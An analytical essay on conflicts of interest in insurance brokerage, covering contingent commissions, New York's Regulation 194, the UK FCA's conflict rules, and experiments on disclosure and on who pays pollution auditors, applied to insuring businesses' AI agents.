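Epstein sees renewal bonuses as closer to profit-based pay, since insurers renew the accounts they have found worth keeping. But clients also decide whether to renew. AIG agreed to pay Marsh according to the share of Marsh's clients that stayed with AIG, and Marsh could raise that share by advising clients not to leave.

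In practice, payments for profit and payments for volume are hard to separate. Agreements generally reward an agency for both, according to *Contingent Commissions and the Management of the Independent Agency* (2016). If an insurer shares its profit only with brokers who place at least $5 million, a broker at $4.9 million has a reason to steer the next client to that insurer, even though the bonus is formally a share of profit.

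Profit-based payments create their own conflict of interest when a client has a loss. In a study of home and auto insurance, the Consumer Federation of America distinguished these payments from "steering commissions" and objected to both (*CFA Study Finds Controversial Contingency Payments Widely Used*, 2005). It warned that an unscrupulous agent might hold back a client's claim to improve the agent's own results with the insurer, though it offered this as a scenario and not as a case it had found (PropertyCasualty360, *Insurer Fees Sway Agent Placements, Group Charges*, 2005). The federation thought that insurers who wanted fewer losses should pay for home safety assessments or driving courses instead.

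### What the client pays

Pass-through is the share of a cost that a seller recovers from its customers through the price. Even at 100 percent pass-through, contingent commissions add a modest amount to most clients' premiums. In Hilliard and Ghosh's sample of 75 US insurers, contingent commissions averaged 1.16 percent of premiums in 2003, while ordinary commissions averaged about 12 percent. At the 1.16 percent average, the contractor with a $20,000 premium would pay about $232 a year toward contingent commissions. At the median insurer, which paid 0.52 percent, the contractor would pay $104.

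A ban might not save the contractor even that much. Brokers help insurers by finding customers and explaining products to them, and CCBJ's *The War On Contingent Commissions*, an article for company lawyers, predicts that insurers forced to drop the bonus would raise standard commissions to compensate.

However, pass-through measures only the cost of the commission, and clients may lose more from the advice. In the example of insurers A and B, the client's share of the bonus was $20,000 if spread evenly over A's policies, but the client lost $50,000 by choosing A. A client who went to A on the advice of a broker who ignored the bonus would still pay for it in the premium, but would lose nothing on the choice of insurer. The pass-through estimate would be the same for both clients.

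CCBJ also argues that contingent commissions add no new conflict, because insurers already pay standard commissions at different rates and nobody proposes to abolish those. The conflict does exist either way, but a contingent commission can make it far larger, as it did with A and B.

Clients could also get worse coverage. Schwarcz (2009), in *Differential Compensation and the “Race to the Bottom” in Consumer Insurance Markets*, argues that when an agent's pay varies by insurer, insurers have less reason to compete on anything except price. Buyers can compare premiums themselves but need help comparing exclusions, and the agent who helps them has a financial stake in which policy they choose. Schwarcz wrote about households, and a large company with its own risk manager can evaluate a policy more easily. A forty-person contractor is probably closer to a household in this respect.

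The decades-long survival of contingent commissions shows at most that they suit the insurers and brokers who agree to them, although defenders often take it as a sign that the payments must be efficient. The payments may not even suit the insurers. The theorists Focht, Richter and Schiller, cited in *Contingent Commissions and the Management of the Independent Agency*, hold that an insurer offering no such agreement would lose business to competitors that did. Each insurer could then be paying only because the others do.

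### Insurers' results

If profit-based payments bring better information, insurers that use them should do better. Ma, Pope and Xie (2014), in *Contingent Commissions, Insurance Intermediaries, and Insurer Performance*, tested this on US data from 1993 to 2008. They measured return on assets, return on equity and two kinds of efficiency, scored by how far each insurer fell short of its best-performing peers. Insurers that paid no contingent commissions were more efficient than insurers that did. But among those that paid them, heavier users were more efficient and had better financial results. The pattern also varied by whether the insurer sold its policies through brokers, independent agents or its own staff.

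The second result may not support the information argument, because profit-based commissions rise automatically when an insurer has a profitable year. Heavy use would therefore go with good results even if the payments had no effect on anyone's behavior. The first result is also hard to interpret, because insurers that pay no contingent commissions may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler policies that cost less to sell. Insurers vary widely in whether and how much they pay, and Colquitt, McCullough and Sommer (2011) examined which characteristics explain the differences in *An Analysis of Contingent Commission Use by Property–Liability Insurers*.

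Defenders also argue that contingent commissions help keep prices steady. An insurer that charges too little raises premiums sharply or cuts cover after a few years. A broker who shares in an insurer's profits has a reason to avoid such insurers, and US property and casualty insurers that pay contingent commissions have had steadier prices over the industry's cycle of cheap and expensive years. Steady prices help a contractor who has to budget, but they can still be high. A client who moved to a cheap insurer in the cheap years and left before the increase might have paid less overall.

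### Share prices after the suit

Using stock prices avoids some of these difficulties, because the suit was filed on a known date and threatened the payments at many companies at once. An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. That difference is investors' estimate of what the news cost the company.

Cheng, Elyasiani and Lin (2010), in *Market reaction to regulatory action in the insurance industry*, used a model that accounts for how calm and turbulent days on the stock market cluster. They found that Spitzer's suit lowered the share prices of brokers as a group, including Marsh's rivals, even though those rivals could have gained by taking its clients. The suit also affected insurers' share prices, mostly by lowering them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that investors were responding to information about the companies and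 not simply panicking.

Hilliard and Ghosh studied only insurers. The 75 companies in their sample lost about 2 percent over the days around the suit and a *New York Times* feature that followed. The three that Spitzer's suit named, AIG, ACE and Hartford, lost 6.7 percent. The other 72 lost 1.8 percent and recovered all of it within 16 trading days. Hilliard and Ghosh take the recovery to mean that investors had decided Spitzer would not pursue those companies. The recovery would also be expected if investors had concluded that insurers could manage without contingent commissions, since several large brokers were already giving them up.

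A company that relied heavily on the payments should have lost more than one that used them little. The 2007 draft found no clear link between use and losses. In the published article, *The Value of Contingent Commissions in the Property–Casualty Insurance Industry* (2012), Ghosh and Hilliard reported that losses did rise with use, and concluded that investors thought the payments valuable to insurers as well as brokers. The link may depend on the design of the test, so it deserves some caution.

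Even if the link is real, share prices can't show why the payments were valuable to insurers. Investors would have marked these insurers down whether the payments had been bringing them better information about risks, which is a defense of contingent commissions, or clients who could have bought the same cover for less elsewhere, which is Spitzer's complaint.

### One broker in Arizona

Testing whether contingent commissions change advice requires a broker's placement records. Wilder's 2002 MIT doctoral dissertation, *Contingency fees and incentives in commercial lines insurance*, used records from a privately held broker in Arizona for 1994 to 2000. Individual agents at the firm decided where to place each policy, and only some of them had a reason to care about the bonus. Wilder could therefore compare two groups of agents who worked for the same firm and dealt with the same insurers. Counting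 policies alone would not have shown whether the bonus affected placements, since a broker might favor an insurer for its service and the insurer might pay a bonus for the same business.

The payments shifted sales toward the insurers that had contingent agreements with the broker. Agents also responded to the thresholds, placing more business with an insurer when the next policy would trigger an unusually large payment. The broker had done nothing illegal, and the data end four years before the Marsh case.

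Wilder found a second problem that would remain even without contingent commissions. Searching the market takes time, so a broker would rather tell a client that its current insurer is still competitive. When prices rise everywhere, the client can't tell whether its insurer has become expensive, and the broker's assurance is hard to believe because the broker would offer it either way. The broker may then have to search just to keep the client. As this account predicts, clients at the Arizona firm changed insurers significantly more often after general price increases.

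This is the most direct evidence on steering, and it comes from a single firm in one state. It shows that the bonus affected where policies went, but a client steered from B to A may have received equivalent cover at the same price and lost nothing. Epstein described a test that would settle the matter, which is to compare the premiums of clients with similar risks according to whether their brokers disclosed the payments. In 2007 he knew of little or no systematic research that did this. Surveys recorded opinions instead. In November 2004 only 65 percent of commercial buyers agreed that brokers always submit a client's business to the best insurer, according to Rough Notes' *Risk Managers' Forum*, but Marsh was in the news that month and most buyers had no way to check.

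### Commissions on AI cover

In theory, AI insurance suits profit-based pay. Epstein thinks such payments make most sense when clients have little or no track record, and hardly any company has a record of losses from AI agents. The Lloyd's market survey found that insurers collect little data on how their clients use AI. A well-informed broker could therefore tell them a lot.

It is less clear that the broker is well informed. A broker can learn whether the contractor lets its AI agent order materials unsupervised and whether anyone checks the estimates. It is harder to learn how often the underlying model gets a beam wrong, because the contractor doesn't know, the developer may know only in part, and the rate can change when the developer updates the model. The broker would be vouching for the client's habits, which are only part of the risk.

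Claims may also be a poor measure of the broker's judgment. In another invented example, a careful broker places 50 AI policies, and each client has a 1 percent chance of a serious loss in a year. The chance of a year without any loss is about 61 percent, so the careful broker misses the full bonus about four years in ten. A careless broker whose clients are twice as risky still has a 36 percent chance of earning it. Epstein makes the general point that a bad result for the broker may be "a random roll of the dice". AI losses may also occur together, because 50 contractors whose agents run on the same model could all suffer from the same fault. Placing more policies would then do less to separate skill from luck, which would weaken the committee's main argument for rewarding volume.

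The delay before a claim adds to the difficulty. In the contractor's case, the beam fails two years after the estimate. A profit share calculated each December would pay the broker twice before the claim arrived, unless the insurer held some of the money back. A volume or growth bonus avoids all these problems because it needs no loss data. An insurer with a new line of AI policies could offer one from the first day, rewarding the broker for steering clients there long before anyone knew whether the cover was any good.

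## The ban on contingent commissions and the disclosure rules that replaced it

After Marsh's $850 million settlement, state officials barred the largest brokers from taking contingent commissions. Five years later they let the brokers resume and relied on disclosure instead. Disclosure is also an attractive rule for AI risk advisers because it costs little and lets them keep their income, but most experiments on disclosure have had discouraging results.

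### A ban on the largest firms only

From January 2005, Marsh, Aon and Willis could not accept contingent commissions. Arthur J. Gallagher was under a similar ban, but smaller brokers could still accept the commissions. In 2006 New York let Marsh and Willis accept them when working as managing general agents, Insurance Journal reported. Such agents do not claim to choose on the buyer's behalf, so taking a share of the insurer's profit conflicts less with their job. In 2007 regulators also allowed the large brokers some payments for supplemental services, according to *Under The Microscope*, Claims Journal's account of a July 2008 hearing held by New York officials.

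Figures cited around that hearing suggest that the ban did not reduce the payments overall. A.M. Best, which rates insurers, estimated that brokers took in $3.7 billion of contingent commissions in 2003. Steve McGill, chief executive of Aon Risk Services, testified that the smaller brokers took in $4.56 billion in 2006. The four large brokers together had earned about $1.2 billion from the payments in 2003, so by these figures everyone else's income from them rose by about 80 percent in three years. That estimate is probably too high, because the $1.2 billion includes income from outside the United States and the two totals may cover different firms. Aon also had a reason to quote a large number, because it was arguing that the rules were unfair to it.

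The large brokers disagreed about what should happen next. Dan Glaser, who ran Marsh, said the uneven rules had clearly hurt the company, which had cut a third of its workforce and lost other employees to smaller rivals. McGill did not accept that contingent commissions inevitably led to steering, and thought stricter industry-wide disclosure rules could address the concern. Both wanted uniform rules, whatever they were. Don Bailey of Willis North America wanted a formal ban on contingent commissions for all brokers, and said Spitzer had "missed a great opportunity" by not imposing one.

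Each firm's position served its own interests. Willis had earned less than a tenth as much from contingent commissions as Marsh, so a universal ban would have cost it little while taking income from its smaller competitors. Marsh had the most to regain. Marsh's losses after 2005 followed a fraud scandal that would have driven clients away under any rules, so Glaser's figures don't show what the ban alone cost.

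No universal ban was ever adopted. The industry blocked several attempts, and in June 2008 a New York appeals court held, in a case Liberty Mutual had fought, that contingent commissions were not illegal, according to Insurance Journal. Illinois released Gallagher from its ban in 2009, and New York, Illinois and Connecticut released the other three brokers in February 2010.

New York's insurance department said that the brokers had complied with their agreements, and that having two sets of rules made it hard for clients to compare brokers' pay and incentives (PropertyCasualty360's *Big brokerages strike deal to allow contingency fee payments by carriers* (2010)). A spokeswoman for the Illinois attorney general said the ban had left Aon "at a competitive disadvantage", but Aon's own spokesman told Insurance Journal that revenue had grown 13 percent from 2006 to 2009, to $7.6 billion, and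 that the company felt it had "a definite advantage" in attracting business. Part of that growth came from Aon's purchase of a large reinsurance broker in 2008, but a big broker could evidently do without contingent commissions.

In return for their release, the three agreed to follow New York's new disclosure rule in every state and not to use their clients' business as leverage with insurers. The rule was weaker in some respects than the disclosure standards they had followed since 2005, so their clients lost some disclosure as well as the ban. The Risk and Insurance Management Society (RIMS), the corporate buyers' association, had hoped that brokers would have to disclose their pay in full if the ban ended. Its director Scott Clark complained that the burden of asking about pay now fell "squarely on the consumer".

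Joe Plumeri, the chief executive of Willis, said in a speech in London that month that disclosure "sounds like transparency, but it can never be true transparency." He argued that a broker who admits to taking contingent commissions still has a reason not to push for the best deal, or to fight for a claim, if doing so would reduce its pay from the insurer.

### What Regulation 194 makes a broker disclose

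New York adopted its disclosure rule, Regulation 194, in January 2010 and set January 1, 2011 as its starting date. It applies to brokers and agents alike. Under the text in the New York State Insurance Department's *Producer Compensation Transparency*, a broker must tell a client four things unasked, by the time the client applies for a policy:

- the broker's role in the sale;
- whether the insurer or another third party will pay the broker for it;
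- that this pay may vary, where applicable, with the policy and insurer the client picks, and with the volume or profitability of the broker's business with the insurer;
- that the client may ask what the broker expects to earn on this policy, and would have earned on any other quote it presented.

The broker can make this disclosure orally but must then put it in writing by the time the insurer issues the policy. The disclosure does not include an amount.

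A client who asks for more information must get it in writing, normally before the insurer issues the policy, though the client can ask up to thirty days afterwards. The broker must give the nature, amount and source of its pay, including pay to its parent or affiliates. It must describe the other quotes it presented, with the cover, the premium and what it would have earned on each. It must also describe any material ownership stake between its group and the insurer's, and state whether the law forbids it to change its commission.

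The definition of pay includes loans, trips, prizes and gifts, and excludes only branded goods worth less than $100 a year from each insurer. Brokers also may not contradict their disclosures, so a broker who repeated Marsh's old assurance that the payments could not influence its advisers would risk breaking the rule.

The earlier example of insurers A and B, in which one more policy would earn the broker a $1 million bonus from A, shows how much a client would learn from disclosure.

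| | Unasked | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A pays the broker | Yes | Yes |
| Volume may affect the pay | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Standard commissions | No | $100,000 from A, $95,000 from B |
| Contingent commission from A | No | An estimate or a range |
| This policy would trigger it | No | Only if the broker's description makes it clear |

The usefulness of the disclosure depends on the last two rows. When a broker does not yet know an amount, the rule lets it give a "reasonable estimate" and describe what the payment depends on. The rule does not specify how to estimate a bonus that depends on many clients' policies. A broker could count only this policy's $20,000 share of the bonus and report total pay of $120,000 from A against $95,000 from B. The client would see a gap of $25,000 when the real one is $1,005,000. A more candid broker would explain the $50 million threshold,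 but the client would also need to know that the broker was at $49 million.

The duty to describe other quotes covers only the quotes the broker presented, so a broker has nothing to report about an insurer it never approached.

Renewals are exempt from the disclosure rules unless the client asks within thirty days before or after the renewal. This matters for AI because an insurer can add an exclusion when a policy renews. The contractor's broker might recommend staying with an insurer that had just excluded generative AI, and might earn a bonus for keeping clients there, without having to mention its pay. If the broker then sold the contractor a separate AI policy, that would be a new sale, and the broker would have to make the four disclosures without being asked.

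Wholesale brokers and managing general agents are also exempt if they have no direct contact with the buyer. When a managing general agent designs an AI policy and sells it through the contractor's broker, only the broker must disclose its pay.

### The brokers' lawsuit

Three insurance firms and two trade associations sued to annul Regulation 194 before it took effect. They argued that the insurance superintendent had no power to make the rule and no evidence that it was needed. They said the department had not counted how many brokers gave in to financial incentives, surveyed clients who thought they had been steered, or checked whether similar rules elsewhere had worked. In *Sullivan Fin. Group, Inc. v Wrynn*, Platkin (2010) upheld the rule, holding that the superintendent did not have to measure the harm or the benefit first and that the challengers had the burden of showing the rule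 was irrational and had not met it.

Platkin partly agreed with the brokers about cost, finding that the record did not support the department's description of the burden as "minimal". The cost would depend on how many clients asked for details, which both sides could only guess. Marsh's experience suggested the number would be low, since very few of its clients had used their right to ask.

The brokers also warned that clients who saw the commissions would demand a share of them, which state law forbids. Platkin answered that brokers would have to refuse. The brokers objected to the duty to describe alternative quotes as well, because they thought it went beyond what the law expects of them. Platkin replied that the rule was needed precisely because brokers have no legal duty to recommend the best or most appropriate cover. A New York client who assumes that a broker must find the best policy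 is therefore mistaken, and a statement of the broker's "role in the sale" is unlikely to correct the mistake unless the broker states plainly that there is no such duty.

An appeals court agreed in March 2012 that the department had the power to make the rule. The brokers had also argued that the rule was unlikely "to effectively increase transparency or protect consumers" (Business Insurance's *NY insurance brokers must disclose source of compensation* (2012)), but the judges declined to second-guess its effectiveness (Insurance Journal's *Court Upholds N.Y. Brokers Disclosure Regulation* (2012)). RIMS, which had called the rule too weak two years earlier, welcomed the decision (Business Insurance's *RIMS applauds New York broker disclosure ruling* (2012)). The rule was still in the state's code in March 2024, with an added paragraph for agents who sell title insurance (Justia's *New York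 Codes, Rules and Regulations*).

### What the largest brokers take now

In 2010 Willis said it would not go back to contingent commissions, and Aon said it had no current plans to. Marsh said its US and Canadian unit would keep refusing them in its core brokerage but take them in other parts of the business, as McQuillian and Whitaker reported. Marsh now receives payments based on volume or profitability mainly through Marsh McLennan Agency, which serves small and midsized US companies, and in parts of its international business. A forty-person contractor is therefore more likely than a multinational to have a broker who earns these payments.

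Marsh's revenue breakdown for 2025 doesn't list contingent payments separately, but income that Marsh has earned and cannot yet bill gives a rough ceiling. Most of that income is contingent payments and one type of reinsurance commission, and Marsh added $1.05 billion of it in 2025. If nearly all contingent payments are recorded this way, they made up at most about 6 percent of the risk and insurance division's $17.3 billion in revenue, compared with 12 percent in 2003.

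In 2009, Gallagher expected to earn about $10 million a year from contingent commissions by 2011. By 2023 it was earning more than $200 million, partly because it had bought many smaller brokers. Excluding acquisitions, its contingent revenue grew 5 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St., slightly less than its base commissions and fees did. Its supplemental revenue grew 20 percent. Supplemental commissions are extra payments at a rate the insurer fixes in advance, usually based on the broker's past results. Fixing the rate removes the jump in pay at a threshold, but a broker still earns more by choosing an insurer that pays a higher supplemental rate.

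### The UK regulator's position in 2026

On July 23, 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published expectations for managing a related conflict in "vertically integrated" insurance businesses, in which one group does several jobs for the same product, such as underwriting it, selling it and providing related services (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA's expectation on conflict of interest management by vertically integrated firms* (2026)). The expectations also cover separate firms with close ownership or financing ties. A group operating in the UK that assessed a company's AI agent, arranged the insurance and underwrote it would closely fit the description of a vertically integrated business.

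Knight, who had just become the FCA's insurance director, wrote in *Managing conflicts of interest in insurance* that such arrangements can be efficient and that a conflict does not make them unacceptable. But Knight also wrote that "disclosure alone is not enough", because telling customers about a conflict does not end a firm's duty to manage it.

Under the FCA's *General insurance* guidance, firms must identify conflicts, prevent or manage them, and be able to prove on request that their controls work. The controls may cover where firms place business, which insurers they put on their panels, what they recommend, how they pay staff and whether the product is fair value. Each part of a group has to show what it adds, and a firm that calls itself independent must operate independently. Firms should assess the risks before they take on new owners or lenders, report important changes promptly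 and consider simplifying a structure that is too complex to supervise.

An earlier case shows what the FCA has in mind. Between 2011 and 2014, Bluefin, a large broker owned by the insurer AXA UK, described its advice as "truly independent" while following a policy of placing more business with AXA. Its brokers did not tell clients about the policy. The FCA fined Bluefin £4,023,800, reduced from £5,748,200 because it settled early. The FCA faulted Bluefin for its misleading claims and for failing to put in place controls on the conflict created by its ownership. Better disclosure would have dealt with the misleading claims but not the lack of controls.

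A month before Knight's statement, the same regulator had proposed dropping several disclosures about conflicts. Under the FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026), intermediaries would no longer have to tell customers whether they own 10 percent or more of an insurer, whether they act for the customer or the insurer, or whether a contract ties them to particular insurers. They would also no longer have to describe the "nature and basis" of their pay. The FCA argues that firms meet these requirements with long lists and general statements about how they might be paid, which customers don't read or recognize as warnings. It would rather make the firm that designs a product ensure fair value than leave customers to judge whether the pay is fair.

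Thomas (2026), in *FCA contacting insurance firms about 'heightened risks' in conflicts of interest*, pointed out the apparent contrast between the two publications. The FCA replied that removing prescriptive requirements gives firms flexibility, that they still have to manage conflicts, and that disclosure "is only part of the picture". The two publications are consistent if the controls work. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, accepted the cut in pay disclosures but wanted any that remained to be simple and tested to check that customers understood them.

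The FCA proposes to drop its requirement for much of what New York makes brokers volunteer, namely a statement of the broker's role and a general account of its pay. New York also gives clients a right to know the amounts, but leaves it to them to use that right. The FCA relies on firms and its own supervisors, so the result depends on how thoroughly it checks. It has written to some firms and warned others to expect requests for data, but it did not tell Thomas how many it had contacted.

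Its reach is also limited. Customers outside the UK and Ireland accounted for 67 percent of the $187 billion in premiums that the London market handled in 2024. The FCA proposes to stop applying its detailed insurance conduct rules when both the customer and the risk are outside the UK, because local regulators usually cover them. If it does, an American contractor who buys AI cover from insurers at Lloyd's would depend mostly on American rules. The FCA's general principles and its requirements for how firms organize themselves would still apply to the London firms.

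### Experiments on disclosure

Plumeri and Knight both doubted that disclosing a conflict of interest resolves it. In several experiments, disclosure left clients worse off.

The best-known test of disclosure is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students acting as clients guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and sent the client a suggested value. The researchers paid clients for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers for their clients' accuracy and others for getting clients to guess high, and told only some clients about the incentive to get high guesses.

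| What the researchers paid the adviser for | Adviser's suggestion | Client's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14 |
| High guesses, client not told | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, client told | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made clients more wary. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 below it when they didn't know about the incentive. But advisers whose incentive was disclosed had raised their suggestions by $4, so their clients guessed slightly higher than clients who weren't told about it. With disclosure, clients earned less and advisers earned more.

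Cain and colleagues gave two explanations. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser may also feel freer to exaggerate once the client has had fair warning. Disclosure shows the client the direction of the bias but not its size. A contractor who hears that the broker earns 15 percent on an AI policy knows that the broker gains from overstating the risk, but not how much to discount the advice.

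The students in the coin-jar experiment had no reputation or clients to lose, so the effect may differ in size among brokers. The discounting problem probably carries over, since a contractor knows less about the chance of an AI loss than the students knew about the jars.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on how clients respond when advisers disclose conflicts of interest. In the basic design, an adviser recommended the worse of two lotteries and earned a bonus if the client chose it. When the adviser disclosed the bonus, clients trusted the recommendation less but were more likely to follow it. They felt pressure to comply, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt, or would deny the adviser a payment they now knew about.

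The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser did not know that the client had received it, when the client could decide in private, or when the client could change their mind later. Regulation 194 provides almost none of this relief. The broker makes the disclosure, often in person, and both sides know it. The client can take the quotes away and decide alone, but must first ask the broker to learn any amounts. Asking is awkward for a client who is reluctant to signal distrust, which may be one reason so few of Marsh's clients did.

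Disclosure can also mislead people who are trying to compare prices. In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them for arranging a loan. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), economists at the Federal Trade Commission, tested the idea in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper. About 90 percent of those who saw only the costs chose correctly, compared with roughly two-thirds of those who also saw a broker's compensation.

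Many borrowers apparently read the broker's payment as an extra cost, although the loan's price already included it. This put brokers at a disadvantage, because a direct lender would not have had to disclose what it earned on the same loan. A disclosure that only some sellers must make can therefore drive clients away from a cheaper product. New York's argument for ending its two-tier system was sound on this point, since Regulation 194 applies to brokers and agents of every size. But the regulation would not help a contractor compare a broker, who must disclose a commission, with a consultant who need not disclose a referral fee from a software vendor.

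Advisers can deliberately exploit gaps in disclosure rules. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies with high commissions, even when another product was better for the customer in every respect. In July 2010, while the research was under way, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy, which combines life cover with an investment. Agents then recommended that product less often and moved to others that also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure.

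Of the four studies, this one is closest to a real insurance market, because the agents believed they were dealing with ordinary customers and had commissions at stake. The agents clearly disliked revealing their commissions, so disclosure had some effect, but it changed which product they pushed without improving their advice. An AI risk adviser has even more places to shift its income, including assessment fees, monitoring software and certificates. Regulation 194 covers only pay that depends on the sale of an insurance policy.

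### Expert buyers and outside comparison

Defenders of disclosure can fairly object that students and life insurance customers are poor stand-ins for corporate risk managers. A large company buys insurance every year, often with professional staff, and can replace its broker or pay it a fixed fee instead of commission. The FCA exempts large commercial insurance from its detailed conduct rules because it thinks such buyers don't need the same protection. RIMS, which represents these buyers, wanted more disclosure, and its members presumably knew what information they could use.

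Expertise helps only if the buyer has the right information. Toro's risk manager knew that Marsh received contingent commissions but not how large they were, and could have used full disclosure. RIMS asked for full disclosure, but Regulation 194 requires it only if the client asks. Even a large company that understands its property insurance may know little about how often an AI agent makes a costly mistake.

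A second defense is that disclosure can work even if clients ignore it, because competitors, journalists, regulators or buyers' associations can use the information to compare advisers. There is some evidence that comparison and competition help. In later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Anagol and colleagues found some signs that competition improved agents' recommendations.

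Regulation 194 does little to help anyone compare what insurers pay brokers. The broker discloses the amounts to one client at a time, in whatever form it chooses, and nobody publishes them. Insurers licensed in New York must keep records of what they pay brokers, so the data for a public comparison already exist. A table of what each insurer pays each broker, and at what thresholds, would let a rival broker or a trade association show that a firm's recommendations follow its bonuses, which a single client could not establish from its own two quotes.

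Disclosure might also persuade advisers to give up the payments. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, ran three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them declined it when they knew they would have to disclose it, so that they could tell clients they had none. After 2004, Willis made a selling point of refusing such payments. The effect depends on the adviser having a choice, and an insurance broker can refuse a volume bonus. A certifier whose whole income comes from the companies it certifies can disclose that fact but cannot easily refuse the money, which is why the bills on AI certifiers include rules about independence.

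A small company can get a second opinion to compare with its broker's advice. Before buying the $10,000 AI policy that its broker recommends, the contractor could pay a fixed fee for a review of its existing policy by another adviser, who agrees to sell it nothing afterwards. At $1,000, the review would cost two-thirds of the $1,500 commission that the broker stands to earn.

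## Pollution auditors and bond raters, two tests of who pays the assessor

A contractor who pays $1,000 for a second opinion that only they will use wants it to be right. A certificate is mainly for other people to rely on, so its buyer may care more about passing. In many countries factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors, and most companies pay for their own bond ratings. Researchers have measured how the payment affects the assessment in both markets, and in the Indian state of Gujarat they also tested a different arrangement for pollution auditors.

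### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers took the Gujarat government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, samples its air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

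The scheme had safeguards against corruption. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could remove auditors for false reports. But the plant still chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (about $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Auditors, plants and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality.

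### What the experiment changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

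- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, for which the researchers had raised the money, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
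- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured emissions at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The figures below for the new system are approximate because they are sums of the study's estimated effects.

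| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit when colleges remeasured | 56% | about 62% |
| False passes | 29 points | about 5 points |
| Reported minus remeasured pollution, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

Auditors' reports on airborne particles under the old system look invented. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, and the colleges found 59 percent. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because it cost less to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a measurement. Under the new system, 39 percent of reported readings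 still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent when the plants were remeasured, so some false reporting continued.

Duflo and colleagues compared the readings of audit firms that worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass under the new system, so the change did not come simply from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The gap between reported and remeasured pollution also suggests more honest reporting within firms, but that estimate is less precise and could be due to chance.

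### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, although *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' own research center, describes a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants". A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

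The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it. The board's penalties explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10 percent of the board's actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70 percent of its actions against plants above ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed a plant's behavior only if the board was likely to punish the plant.

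The researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the board. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, these improved compliance modestly but at a high cost, because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### What the design can't separate

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the payer changed. The new system also raised the audit fee to nearly twice the old price and had someone check the auditors' work for the first time. Every plant in the new system got all of these changes, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately.

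The evidence on two of the parts, the bonus for accuracy and the surprise checks, is weaker. Pollution reported under the new system fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so another change at the start of that year could also explain the jump. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately when their clients had recently had a surprise remeasurement, which suggests that the checks mattered too.

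The parts probably also depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could pocket the extra money or take a side payment from the plant. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would win business if plants still chose their auditors. Without a set fee, a randomly assigned auditor might be unable to afford the samples.

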